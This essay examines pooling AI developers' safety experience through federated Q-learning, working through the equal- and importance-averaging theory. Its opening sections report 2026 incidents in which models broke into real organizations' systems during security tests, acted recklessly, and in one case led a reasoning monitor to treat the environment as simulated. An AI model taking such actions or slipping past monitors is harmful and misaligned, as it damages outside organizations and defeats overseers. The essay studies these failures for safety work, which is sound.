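# Federated learning of safety experience among rival AI developers, and what uneven data coverage does to its benefit

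## What pooling safety experience would mean

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold separately. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a coordinator only the resulting changes to the model. The coordinator merges these changes into a common model and sends it back. Google researchers devised the method for mobile phones. It might also let rival AI developers learn from one another's safety problems without sharing their records.

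In 2026 several of these rivals separately ran into much the same problem. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real outside organizations' computer systems during security tests. In these tests a model has to find hidden information on a simulated network, but mistakes in the set-up had left a path open to the real internet. Anthropic described four incidents, the earliest from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Google's three happened in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). A Meta spokesperson said the company's model had behaved much as other companies' models had, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). All three companies used the same outside testing firm, Irregular, which on July 29 also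 told OpenAI of an incident of this kind.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started looking for incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a different break-in by its own models. One developer's disclosure was thus useful to another within days. This only partly supports pooling, because Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. A prompt warning from Irregular, their shared supplier, would have done more good than any joint training. A pool also can't include incidents that nobody has noticed. The rarity of the events is a better reason for pooling, since it leaves each developer with few examples to learn from. Irregular put them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and when Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts,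 it found the same four incidents, seven test runs in all, and nothing else as severe.

### Safety experience, and why it stays private

Safety experience is what a developer learns from incidents, misuse attempts, red-team tests (in which testers play the attacker) and failures of its own models. Part of it concerns what users and attackers attempt, such as jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) or the use of a chatbot for propaganda. OpenAI publishes some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists several OpenAI reports on malicious use, including one on a covert Iranian influence operation. This knowledge should transfer well between companies, since an attacker blocked by one developer can try another.

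The ways a developer's own model fails are more specific to that model. Anthropic traced its incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a readiness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. When the company rebuilt a misconfigured test in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer Claude models did so in roughly 30%. If models from a single company differ that much, one company's failure rates are a poor guide to a competitor's. Developers can still turn each other's failures into tests, as Anthropic did when it built a scenario from parts of OpenAI's disclosed break-in and ran its own models through it.

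The remaining part is knowledge of which countermeasures work. Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions in real time caught such behavior reliably. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This finding would be useful to any developer that relies on monitors of this type.

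Companies rarely hand over the raw records behind such lessons, partly to protect user privacy. Some business customers want no records kept at all. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention, under which the provider does not store the customer's exchanges. Other records are dangerous to share because a transcript of a successful attack can serve as instructions for another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have exchanged reports on threats and vulnerabilities since March 2025, mentioned material too sensitive to publish for this reason in its *Progress Update*. Anthropic withheld most of its incident transcripts to protect the organizations that its models had attacked.

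Trade secrets may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. The closest study, *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), comes from the self-driving-car industry. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve company employees who work with crash and near-crash records. They found that these records reveal a good deal about the models and infrastructure of the company that compiled them, and that the interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge rather than a public good. Twelve interviews are a small sample, but the researchers concluded that companies are held back more by a lack of motive to share than by a lack of means, and federated learning supplies only the means.

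### How federated learning works

Federated learning gets its name and basic method from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to use what people type to improve phone software, such as next-word prediction, without uploading the text. In a pool of AI developers, an aggregator (a server or body that the members trust) would send every developer the current common model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each developer would train its copy for τ steps on its own records, which stay where they are, then send back the changed parameters or just the difference from what it received. The aggregator would average the contributions into a new common model and send that out to start the next cycle.

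McMahan and colleagues called the procedure federated averaging, and they weighted each contribution by the amount of data behind it. If developer k has T_k records and ends the round with parameters w_k, the new common model is

w_new = (T_1 · w_1 + T_2 · w_2 + … + T_K · w_K) / (T_1 + T_2 + … + T_K)

where K is the number of developers. Suppose three developers hold 100, 300 and 600 records, and after local training one particular parameter stands at 5, 3 and 2. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the new value is 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.6. When all hold the same number of records, T each, every weight is 1/K, which is equal averaging.

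Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks sometimes produces a useless model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognize handwritten digits, each on 600 examples, with no overlap. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it made smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the aggregator begins every round by sending out one common model. Repeating the rounds matters too. Earlier work on a simpler class of problems had shown that averaging only once, at the end, can in the worst case leave the group no better off than one member training alone.

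A pool of AI developers would have less trouble with communication than a population of phones, but weaker privacy. McMahan and colleagues expected a great many participants with little data each and slow connections, so they worked mainly to reduce the number of exchanges, and cut it by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the standard method. A handful of large companies with vast logs would hardly notice the burden of communication. An update usually contains much less information than the data behind it, and never more, but for one simple kind of language model it reveals exactly which words a user typed. Summing many updates makes such details harder to recover, but a pool of six companies would have few updates to sum.

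### Situations, responses and values

Much of safety experience concerns which responses to a situation turn out well. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns this from the consequences of what it does. The system meets a situation, chooses a response, receives a reward (here, a number between 0 and 1) and moves to a new situation. A policy is a rule for choosing responses. In the technical papers, a situation is a state, a response is an action, and a situation paired with one possible response is a cell.

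The aim is to know, for every cell, how much reward will follow in the long run if the system gives that response now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The choice of γ matters for safety because Irregular's incidents usually came late, after hundreds of turns. With γ = 0.9, an event a hundred steps away has a weight below one thirty-thousandth, so it has almost no effect on what the system learns. With γ = 0.99, the weight is about 0.37.

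The Q-table holds the current estimate of long-run reward for each cell, and Q-learning is a method for improving the estimates one experience at a time. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, gave the update in this form:

Q_new(s, a) = (1 − η) · Q_old(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q_old(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the response, r is the reward and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is over all responses a′ available in s′, and the learning rate η controls how much one experience can change the estimate.

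An AI agent that finds a password in a public file while working on a task can use it, ignore it, or ask its user. Suppose the table lists a value of 4.0 for asking. The agent asks, earns a reward of 1, and reaches a situation where the best response has a value of 6.0. With γ = 0.9, the value calculated from this one experience is 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4. With η = 0.1, the estimate for asking moves a tenth of the way from 4.0 to 6.4, which brings it to 4.24. The entries for using and ignoring the password do not change, because the agent tried neither. The quality of a developer's table is therefore limited by its coverage, meaning how often each cell appears in the developer's data.

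In the federated version, each developer keeps its own table, makes τ such updates from its own experience and sends the table to the aggregator, which averages the tables cell by cell and returns the result. Safety experience fits this scheme fairly well. Misuse attempts show which situations arise, a model's failures pair a response with its consequences, and a tested countermeasure is a response whose value somebody has measured. But language models have no such table, and the situations they encounter are free text that rarely repeats word for word. The table is still a useful starting point because it allows an exact calculation of how much uneven coverage reduces the benefit of pooling.

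### The argument for pooling

Pooling safety experience is meant to let each developer learn nearly as much as it would from reading everyone's records. In the best case, the speedup is linear, meaning each of K developers needs only about 1/K of the data it would need alone. The argument depends on five premises.

1. The developers jointly cover the problem. No single developer has to have met every hazard, but for each cell that matters, at least one of them must have data. Woo and colleagues proved that for Q-learning such joint coverage can be enough. Whether AI developers have it is less certain, since companies that buy tests from the same supplier may share the same gaps. Anthropic admitted that before the incidents it had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

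2. The aggregator can tell who knows what. Equal averaging gives the untested guess of a developer that has never met a situation the same weight as the estimate of one that has met it a thousand times. Weighting by total records, as in federated averaging, does not cure this, because the company with the largest logs may have no experience of the hazard in question.

3. The developers face the same problem. The same response to the same situation must have the same consequences for all of them, and they must score those consequences alike. The 2026 incidents give some reason for doubt. Google did not consider its model's behavior misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Anthropic in July called its own cases closer to an operational failure, and in September it judged them misaligned after all. Developers that grade similar events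 so differently would be feeding different rewards into one table.

4. Their models allow something to be combined. Federated averaging needs networks of identical design with a common starting point, and rivals keep their main models secret. They could instead train a smaller component together, such as a detector that watches for attacks. A detector of this kind appears in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where federated training across four different domains came within 0.03 of training on the merged records, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In the weakest domain both versions did poorly, at 0.589 and 0.619, so there was not much for federation to lose.

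5. The developers can contribute honestly, safely and lawfully. An update may leak secrets, a member may send useless or doctored contributions, and competition law limits what rivals may do together. Fear alone can be enough to stop the flow: the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* includes a warning that sharing quickly loses its value once participants expect it to bring regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

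## How uneven coverage cancels the speedup, and how weighting restores it

A pool of developers can learn about a hazard that only one of them has encountered, but how much data it needs depends on how the aggregator combines their tables. With equal averaging, one such hazard can cancel the entire K-fold speedup in the best known guarantee. Importance averaging gives more weight in each cell to the developers that have visited it more often, and its guarantee retains the speedup. Both results come from the theory of federated Q-learning and assume that the developers face the same problem.

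### Measuring coverage

Suppose each of K developers collects T samples, where a sample is one step of experience. Let μ_k(s, a) be the long-run share of developer k's samples that fall in the cell (s, a). The theory uses three numbers computed from these shares:

- μ_min is the smallest share that any developer has in any cell.
- μ_avg, the average coverage, is the average share of all K developers in the cell where that average is smallest.
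- C_het, the heterogeneity factor, is the largest ratio, over all developers and cells, of one developer's share in a cell to the average share in that cell.

μ_min is zero if even one developer has missed even one cell, but μ_avg is zero only if every developer has missed the same cell. K · μ_avg · T is the expected number of visits by all developers combined to the least-visited cell.

C_het is 1 when all developers have identical shares. It cannot exceed K, because the average share in a cell is at least 1/K of any one developer's share. It reaches K when one developer makes all the visits to some cell. For example, if there are four developers and that developer's share is 0.2, the average share is 0.05 and C_het is 4.

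Let ε be the largest error the developers will accept in any entry of the Q-table. A linear speedup means that the T needed to get within ε falls in proportion to 1/K. Statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so with T fixed, the error falls as 1/√K, and four developers get half the error of one.

### From full coverage to joint coverage

*Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gave an early proof of linear speedup. The proof allows several local steps between exchanges and lets each developer learn from one continuous run of experience, in which each situation depends on the one before. Earlier proofs had left out one or the other of these complications.

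Their bound on the average squared error has three parts. The first comes from the arbitrary starting table and dies away exponentially as T grows. Chance variation in the samples causes the second, which is proportional to η/K, where η is the learning rate. The third is proportional to (τ − 1) · η². It arises because the developers' tables drift apart during the τ local steps, and it disappears if they exchange after every step. Only the second part shrinks as developers join, so the speedup is linear only where that part dominates. Khodadadian and colleagues arranged this with a learning rate that falls roughly as 1/T, and their developers then need only about K exchanges in all. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the data that each developer needs grows as

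S² / (K · μ_min^5 · (1 − γ)^9 · ε²)

where S is the number of situations and γ is the discount factor. The K in the denominator is the linear speedup. The trouble lies in μ_min^5. If a developer's rarest cell becomes ten times rarer, the requirement can rise 100,000-fold, and if a developer never visits some cell, the formula gives no finite amount. This theorem therefore covers only developers that could each have learned the whole table alone, given enough time.

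Woo and colleagues removed the restriction. For equal averaging they showed that the data each developer needs grows as

C_het / (K · μ_avg · (1 − γ)^5 · ε²)

and for importance averaging as

1 / (K · μ_avg · (1 − γ)^5 · ε²)

Both formulas contain μ_avg in place of μ_min, so the developers only need to cover the cells jointly. If nobody has seen a hazard, μ_avg is zero and both formulas fail. The improvement is large even when every developer covers every cell. If every developer's share in the scarcest cell is 1%, that share multiplies the requirement by 10 billion in the old formula and by 100 in the new ones.

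The formula for equal averaging has C_het in the numerator and K in the denominator. When only one developer sees some cell, C_het equals K, so the two cancel and only 1/μ_avg remains. But μ_avg also depends on K. If that developer's share in the cell is f, the average share is f/K, and the requirement becomes proportional to K/f. Each new member with no experience of the cell therefore weakens the guarantee instead of just failing to improve it. Under importance averaging, the requirement is proportional to 1/f however many members join.

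### What happens in one cell

The arithmetic of a single cell explains the loss. Take four developers that start a round with the same table, and a cell that only one of them visits, 50 times before the next exchange, with a learning rate of 0.05. Leave out chance variation and assume that every experience points to the same correct value. Each Q-learning update then keeps 1 − η = 0.95 of the previous error, so after 50 visits the visiting developer has 0.95^50, or about 0.077, of its initial error. The other three have learned nothing about the cell and still have all of theirs. Under equal averaging, the common table ends the round with

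(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.077) / 4 ≈ 0.77

of the initial error. The visiting developer had removed 92% of the error, and the averaging put most of it back. Longer local training would hardly help, since even a perfect estimate from one developer would leave three quarters of the old error in the average. It takes 18 rounds, or 900 visits, to bring the error below 1%. Working alone at the same learning rate, the visiting developer would need 90 visits.

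Importance averaging corrects for this with the visit counts. After N_k visits, developer k still has the fraction (1 − η)^(N_k) of the initial error. Woo and colleagues weight its estimate by the inverse of that fraction:

weight of developer k = (1 − η)^(−N_k) / [(1 − η)^(−N_1) + … + (1 − η)^(−N_K)]

In the example, the visiting developer's term is 0.95^(−50), which is about 13, and each of the others has a term of 1. The terms add up to 16, so the visiting developer has a weight of 13/16, or 0.81, and the others have 1/16 each. The remaining error is

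(13/16) · 0.077 + (3/16) · 1 ≈ 0.25

and four rounds bring it below 1%. Written generally, the fraction that remains after a round is K divided by the sum of the terms (1 − η)^(−N_k). This is the harmonic mean of the developers' individual errors, whereas equal averaging produces their arithmetic mean. A harmonic mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the two agree only if all the numbers are the same. So in this noise-free setting importance averaging never does worse, and it does better whenever the visit counts differ.

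The aggregator could also ignore the three developers without experience and adopt the visiting developer's estimate, which would leave an error of only 0.077. But a developer that has visited a cell only once may have had an unusual experience, and the whole pool would then adopt its estimate. Importance weights depend on the amount of evidence. After one visit, the visiting developer has a weight of 0.26 and each of the others 0.25, so one unusual case barely changes the common table. After 100 visits, the visiting developer's weight is 0.98.

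This caution is also why, in the example, the pool has 0.25 of the error left after a round, while the sole holder has 0.077. At the same learning rate, the common table learns more slowly but also fluctuates less, so the pool can use a higher learning rate. The guarantee for the cell is then the same for the pool as for the developer alone.

### Four developers and four hazards

Suppose a pool has four developers and four types of hazard, with each type treated as one cell. The factor (1 − γ)^5 · ε² is the same in every comparison, so dropping it leaves a relative data need per developer of C_het/(K · μ_avg) for equal averaging and 1/(K · μ_avg) for importance averaging. For a developer working alone, the relative need is 1 divided by its share in its rarest cell.

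| Who sees what | Alone | Equal averaging | Importance averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Every developer sees all four types equally often | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Each developer sees only one type, a different one for each | Never | 4 | 1 |
| C. Only the fourth developer sees type 4, in 1% of its cases | 100 for the fourth, never for the others | 400 | 100 |

In case A, every share is 1/4, so μ_avg is 1/4 and C_het is 1. Pooling cuts the need from 4 to 1, the full fourfold gain, and weighting makes no difference.

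In case B, each developer sees only one type of hazard, which no other developer sees. The average share is again 1/4, but C_het is now 4. No developer could learn all four types alone. Equal averaging lets each developer learn them all at a relative need of 4, the same as for a developer working alone in case A. Importance averaging lowers the relative need to 1, so each developer learns all four types in the time it would take to learn only its own type alone.

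In case C, the first three developers divide their cases evenly among types 1, 2 and 3. The fourth meets each of those types in 33% of its cases and type 4 in the remaining 1%. The average share of type 4 is 0.0025, and C_het is 4. Equal averaging needs 4/(4 × 0.0025) = 400, and importance averaging needs 100. The fourth developer would also need 100 for type 4 if it worked alone, because no other developer has data on type 4.

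Pooling therefore does not speed up learning about a rare type for the only developer that has data on it, while the others learn something they otherwise could not. The sole holder benefits only in other cells. In case C, the fourth developer's relative need for each common type would be about 3 if it worked alone, and pooling lowers this to 0.75. That may be a fair exchange, but it depends on the other members having useful data to contribute. A company whose experience includes everyone else's would teach the others about its rare cases and gain only on the common ones, where it already has plenty of data. Equal averaging makes the exchange worse for the sole holder, because the shared entry for type 4 would be less reliable than the fourth developer's own, and the company would do better to keep a private copy.

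Suppose m of the K developers see a rare hazard, each with the same share f, and everything else is more common and evenly spread. Each of the m developers would need 1/f alone. Importance averaging lowers this to 1/(m · f), so the speedup on that hazard equals m, the number of developers that have seen it. Equal averaging requires K/(m² · f), which improves on 1/f only if m is larger than the square root of K. In a pool of six, at least three members would have to see the hazard for equal averaging to give them a better guarantee than working alone.

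If three developers each encountered a security-test incident like those of 2026 at a rate of 1 in 10,000 simulations, Irregular's upper limit, the relative need would be 10,000 for one developer alone and about 3,300 in a pool. If only one of the three encountered it, the need would stay at 10,000 with importance averaging and rise to 30,000 with equal averaging. Pooling among a few companies divides the data requirement by a small number at best, so very rare events still take a lot of data to learn about.

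To apply these weights, the aggregator needs each developer's visit count for each cell. These counts may themselves be sensitive, since they reveal which hazards a company has run into.

### The simulation and the range of the theorem

Woo and colleagues compared the two rules on a small artificial problem with 2 situations, 20 possible responses and a discount factor of 0.9. Each simulated developer always chose the same response, so none could have learned the whole table alone. The researchers varied the number of developers from 20 to 100 and the number of local steps τ from 1 to 100, and repeated the simulation 100 times. Importance averaging converged faster than equal averaging, but there was almost no difference when the developers exchanged after every step.

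This is what one would expect from the single-cell arithmetic. In the example with four developers, one visit per round leaves 0.988 of the error under equal averaging and 0.987 under importance averaging. Ten visits leave 0.90 and 0.86. The difference becomes large only at 50 visits, which leave 0.77 and 0.25. Weighting matters when developers train for a long time between exchanges. Rival companies would probably train this way, since each exchange would need coordination and perhaps a legal review.

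The simulation does not test the theorems directly, because its learning rates are larger than those the theorems cover. For equal averaging, the guarantee uses a rate of order K · (1 − γ)^4 · ε²/C_het. For importance averaging, the rate is the same without the division by C_het. With 20 developers, γ = 0.9 and a permitted error of 1 (values in this problem can reach 10), these rates are about 0.0001 and 0.002. The simulation used rates of 0.05 and 0.2.

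Part of the simulation also uses too many local steps for the theorem to apply. Within the theorem's range, every importance weight stays between 1/(3K) and 3/K, so with K = 20 developers no weight exceeds 0.15. A simulated developer that trains for 100 steps at the lower rate of 0.05 and divides its time evenly between the two situations visits each of its two cells about 50 times. Its weight there is 13/(13 + 19), or about 0.41, which is well above the 0.15 limit.

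Where the theorems apply, the importance weights stay within a factor of three of equal weights, so the two rules cannot differ much. Yet their guarantees differ by a factor of C_het, which can be as large as K. Part of that gap may come from the method of proof. The guarantees are upper bounds on how much data is sufficient, so they cannot show that equal averaging needs C_het times as much. The single-cell arithmetic and the simulation are better evidence that equal averaging wastes rare experience, and both concern long local training.

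The simulation is also a limited test of what new members add. If developers are spread evenly, there is one for each response when there are 20 developers and five when there are 100. Going from 20 to 100 therefore multiplies the data on every cell by five but leaves C_het at 20. An AI company that joined a pool might bring experience of hazards the others had never met, but the simulation covers only the case where it brings more of what they already had.

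### Hidden constants and start-up costs

The formulas describe how the data requirement grows but leave out constant factors and logarithms, so they cannot give the number of records needed for, say, six developers and a discount factor of 0.99. Ratios such as 400 to 100 in case C compare two guarantees, and actual performance may follow them only loosely.

The formula for equal averaging can also overstate the relative need, because μ_avg and C_het may come from different cells. Suppose one of four developers sees a common hazard in 40% of its cases and the other three never see it, while all four see a rare hazard in 1% of their cases. The rare hazard sets μ_avg at 0.01 and the common one sets C_het at 4, so the formula gives a relative need of 100. Applied to each hazard separately, it gives 10 for the common one and 25 for the rare one.

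Both guarantees also require a minimum amount of experience from each developer, which does not fall as K grows, because each developer's records must run long enough to reflect the long-run frequencies of its situations. The K-fold gain applies only to the experience needed beyond this minimum. A thousand developers with ten steps each would still know nothing of a failure that, like most of Irregular's incidents, appears only after hundreds of steps.

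The guarantees also depend on the discount factor γ. *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning* (Salgia and Chi, 2024) lists the known guarantees for the simpler case in which every developer can sample every cell at will. The sample requirement grows as 1/((1 − γ)^4 · ε²) for one developer using ordinary Q-learning, and as 1/(K · (1 − γ)^5 · ε²) for the pooled method of Woo and colleagues. With γ = 0.9, the extra factor of 1 − γ raises the pooled requirement tenfold, which cancels the benefit of pooling ten developers. A pool of six would therefore have a weaker guarantee than one developer alone, and with γ = 0.99 the pool would need more than 100 members to have a stronger one. This gap reflects the proofs available in 2023 more than any real disadvantage of pooling, and later work has closed it for the simpler case.

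### Newer results on data and communication

Salgia and Chi closed this gap with a method called Fed-DVR-Q, for which the requirement grows as 1/(K · (1 − γ)^3 · ε²). No method can do better, apart from constants and logarithms. Between exchanges, each developer averages a large batch of samples and takes a single, more accurate step instead of many small, noisy ones. The method is designed to halve the remaining error in each stage. In a simulation with five developers, three situations, two responses and 10 million samples per developer, it ended with a smaller error than Woo and colleagues' method and transmitted much less. When Salgia and Chi raised the number of developers from 5 to 25, the data each one needed fell as 1/K, and the amount of communication did not change.

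They also proved that the usual kind of federated Q-learning, with equal averaging, needs at least on the order of 1/(1 − γ) rounds of exchange, up to logarithmic factors, to gain any speedup. This is because Q-learning is biased upward. Each update uses the highest estimate among the available responses, which tends to be an overestimate. If two responses are both worth 5 and chance errors put their estimates at 4 and 6, the update uses 6. Developers that train separately for a long time all err upward, so averaging their estimates cannot cancel the errors. Below the minimum number of rounds, a pool of any size has an error of about the same order as a single developer's.

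This lower bound is informative about long horizons but is of little use in particular cases. It is an unknown constant times 1/(1 − γ), divided by the squared logarithm of the number of samples per cell. For γ = 0.99 and a million samples, that is about half a round times the constant. The guarantee for Fed-DVR-Q is more concrete and allows for about 2,100 rounds when γ = 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and the permitted error is 0.1. An automated system could manage that many, but companies could not if they wanted to inspect each update before sending it.

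Evaluating a fixed policy is much easier. Salgia and Chi point to earlier work in which one exchange was enough for a linear speedup on that task, because the update does not involve choosing the highest estimate. Developers that only want to measure how well an agreed countermeasure works could therefore share their results once, but they need repeated exchanges to find the best response together.

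Discounting gives late failures little weight. In *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) replaced the discounted goal with learning the highest average reward per step over an unlimited run. They again proved a linear speedup, and the number of exchanges did not depend on the number of developers. The data requirement rises faster as the permitted error ε shrinks, scaling with 1/ε³ rather than the 1/ε² of the discounted results. Like Salgia and Chi, they assumed that every developer can sample every cell from a simulator, so neither result covers a pool in which some members have never seen a hazard.

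Other work lets the developers choose what to try as they learn. *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Federated Q-Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) examines the total reward lost while learning, compared with using the best policy from the start. Earlier worst-case guarantees let this loss grow with the square root of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues proved that it grows only logarithmically if the best response in each situation beats the alternatives by a clear margin. This result could apply to sandbox tests, where developers can deliberately try a response that nobody has data on. It is less useful for incidents involving real users, where trying a bad response to learn from it would cause harm.

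The newest result on uneven coverage is a theorem in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026). The paper mainly concerns pool members that send false data, but it also covers the case in which all members are honest and each sees only some of the cells. During a round, the developers leave the common table unchanged. Each developer averages all its experiences in a cell into a single estimate of what the entry should be, and the aggregator combines only the estimates from developers that can observe that cell.

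In this theorem the data requirement grows as 1/(n · λ · (1 − γ)^5 · ε²), where n is the size of the smallest group of developers that can observe a cell, and λ is the smallest share that any developer has in a cell it can observe. With a group of one, the formula would match importance averaging in all three cases of the four-developer example. It gives a larger requirement than importance averaging when members of a group have very different amounts of experience. If two developers meet a hazard in 10% and 0.1% of their cases, λ is 0.001, the share of the less experienced one, so n · λ is 0.002. Importance averaging uses the sum of the two shares, 0.101, so its requirement is about 50 times smaller.

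Maity and Mitra's method needs far fewer rounds of exchange, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of developers and samples. In the analysis by Woo and colleagues, it grows in proportion to the number of developers and also rises as the scarcest cell becomes rarer, so a pool set up to study rare hazards would have to exchange especially often.

A handful of AI companies is too few to meet the theorem's minimum n. The theorem requires at least 2 · ln(16 · T · C/δ) developers for every cell, where C is the number of cells and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. With four cells, 10 million samples per developer and a δ of 5%, the minimum is 47 developers with experience of each hazard, so the theorem does not cover a hazard known to only one company, or even to ten. The guarantee for importance averaging still applies to such a hazard,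 but it requires small learning rates and frequent exchanges.

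## Learning from past records, rare hazards and shared blind spots

Most safety experience is a fixed log of what models did and what followed. A developer that learns from a log cannot go back and try another response, so it may come to trust one that looked good once or twice by luck. Pessimism corrects for this by lowering the estimated value of responses on which there is little data. It also means that the members' pooled records only have to cover what the best policy would do. But pooling cannot teach anyone about a hazard missing from every log, and rivals that use the same tests are likely to miss the same hazards.

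### Why a log flatters untested responses

Developers cannot repeat an incident involving real users or outside companies to see how a different response would have turned out. They may also not learn of it until months later. When Anthropic searched 141,006 finished test runs in July 2026, it found incidents dating back to April, and two of the affected organizations had not noticed them.

Simulated tests give developers some control over which situations they observe. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the incident transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence, and watched what they did. The results show that a single record can mislead. An internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and in July the company cited this as one reason for cautious optimism. But the same model continued the attack in most of the restarted runs.

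A learner that always picks the response with the best average will make this mistake systematically. Suppose one response has succeeded in 90% of 1,000 records, and nine others appear once each and have a true success rate of 50%. The chance that at least one of the nine has a perfect record is 1 − 0.5^9, or 99.8%, so the learner will almost certainly replace a 90% response with a 50% one. If it could act, it would try the new response again and soon discover the error, but it can't do this when it has only a log. In Q-learning, the error also spreads to the estimates for earlier situations.

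A penalty that shrinks as the number of records, N, grows prevents a response with one lucky record from outranking a well-tested one. With a penalty of 1/√N, the well-tested response's score drops from 0.90 to 0.87, and the score of the response with one record drops from 1 to 0.

Pessimism is harder to apply when developers pool their records. If each developer set the penalty from its own records alone, it would heavily penalize a good response it had never seen, even if a rival had thousands of records of that response succeeding. The penalty should therefore depend on how many records of the response the developers have in total.

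### How FedLCB-Q works

*Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Woo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) builds such a penalty into a method called FedLCB-Q (LCB stands for lower confidence bound). Its theory divides experience into episodes of H steps, with a separate table for each step. Later rewards count in full, so H takes the place of the discount factor. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and every estimate starts at 0.

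For a given cell, let N_old be the number of visits by all developers up to the last exchange, n_k the number of visits by developer k since then, n the sum of the n_k, and N = N_old + n. The method repeats four steps.

1. Local updates. Each developer works through its recorded episodes and updates the cells it finds there:

   Q_new(s, a) = (1 − η) · Q_old(s, a) + η · [r + V(s′)]

   V(s′) is the value of the next situation in the last common table, and it stays fixed until the next exchange.

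2. Rescaled learning rates. The learning rate is

   η = K(H + 1) / [N_old + K(H + 1) · n_k]

It falls quickly as the developer revisits a cell between exchanges, which keeps the separate tables from drifting far apart. It falls more slowly as the pool's total grows.

3. Weighting by visit counts. The aggregator gives developer k's estimate the weight

   (1/K) · [N_old + K(H + 1) · n_k] / [N_old + (H + 1) · n]

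This is a form of importance averaging that also uses the pool's older experience, so a burst of recent visits by one developer cannot overwhelm it.

4. A pooled penalty. From the weighted average the aggregator subtracts

   [(H + 1) · n / (N_old + (H + 1) · n)] · c · H² / √N

   where c combines a constant and a logarithm. It then sends the new table and the pooled counts to all developers. A situation's value never goes down from one exchange to the next, because the aggregator keeps the old value if the new one is lower.

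In an example with four developers and episodes of nine steps, a cell has 400 earlier visits. Since the last exchange, one developer has visited it ten times and the others not at all. The visiting developer's learning rate falls from 0.091 to 0.05 over the ten visits, and its final estimate is half the old estimate and half new experience. Its weight is 0.4, and each of the others has 0.2. The common estimate is therefore 80% old and 20% new, and each of the ten new experiences contributes 2%. Each would also contribute 2% if the ten visits had been spread over all four developers. With these learning rates and weights, it makes no difference which developer holds a record, so the loss that equal averaging causes disappears.

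The bracketed part of the penalty is also 0.2 in this example, because the old estimate already includes the earlier penalties. The rest of the penalty shrinks as 1/√N, so four developers with equal experience of a cell need half the penalty that one would need alone.

A cell that nobody has visited gets no penalty, and its estimated value stays at 0. Rewards are never negative, so 0 cannot be an overestimate, but it can still lead the method to rank an untried response above a tested one. With H = 10 and c = 1, the penalty after the first exchange is 100/√N, which exceeds the highest possible value of 10 until the pool has 100 records of the cell. Before that, a tested response can have an estimate below 0. A safety pool would need a better default here, such as stopping to ask a person.

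### Why covering the best policy is enough

The guarantee for FedLCB-Q depends on the average single-policy concentrability, written C*_avg. It measures how much scarcer the pool's records are than the best policy's visits, in the cell where the shortage is worst:

C*_avg = the maximum, over all steps h and cells (s, a), of min{d*_h(s, a), 1/S} / d_avg,h(s, a)

Here d*_h(s, a) is the share of episodes in which the best policy meets situation s at step h and gives response a. The denominator is the same share in the developers' records, averaged over all K developers. S is the number of situations, and the cap of 1/S keeps a few very common situations from dominating the measure. A cell that the best policy never visits counts as 0, even if no developer has recorded it. If the best policy visits a cell that no developer has recorded, C*_avg is infinite.

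Suppose there are 20 situations, and the best policy visits a particular cell in 2% of episodes. One of four developers also visits that cell in 2% of its episodes, and the other three have never seen it. The average share across developers is 0.5%, so the ratio of the best policy's share to the average is 4. The data requirement depends on C*_avg/K, which is 4/4 = 1 if this is the worst cell. The experienced developer would have the same value alone, so pooling again doesn't help it learn about the cell faster, but it does give the others access to its experience.

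Pessimism removes the need for records of responses other than the best one, because it makes each estimate a lower bound on the response's true value, with high probability. Say the best response is worth 8.0 and its estimate after the penalty is 7.5. The learner will choose another response only if its estimate is at least as high, for example 7.6. That response is then worth at least 7.6, so the learner loses at most 0.4. The possible loss depends on how well the pooled records cover the best response, and missing records of bad responses do no harm. Without pessimism, the pool would need records of every cell to rule out a chance overestimate.

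Incident records mostly show responses that went wrong. If the right response to a misconfigured test is to stop and report the problem, at least one developer must have records of a model doing so and of what followed. Developers that pool only their failures may leave C*_avg infinite, so they should also share uneventful cases that a model handled well.

### How much data and how many exchanges

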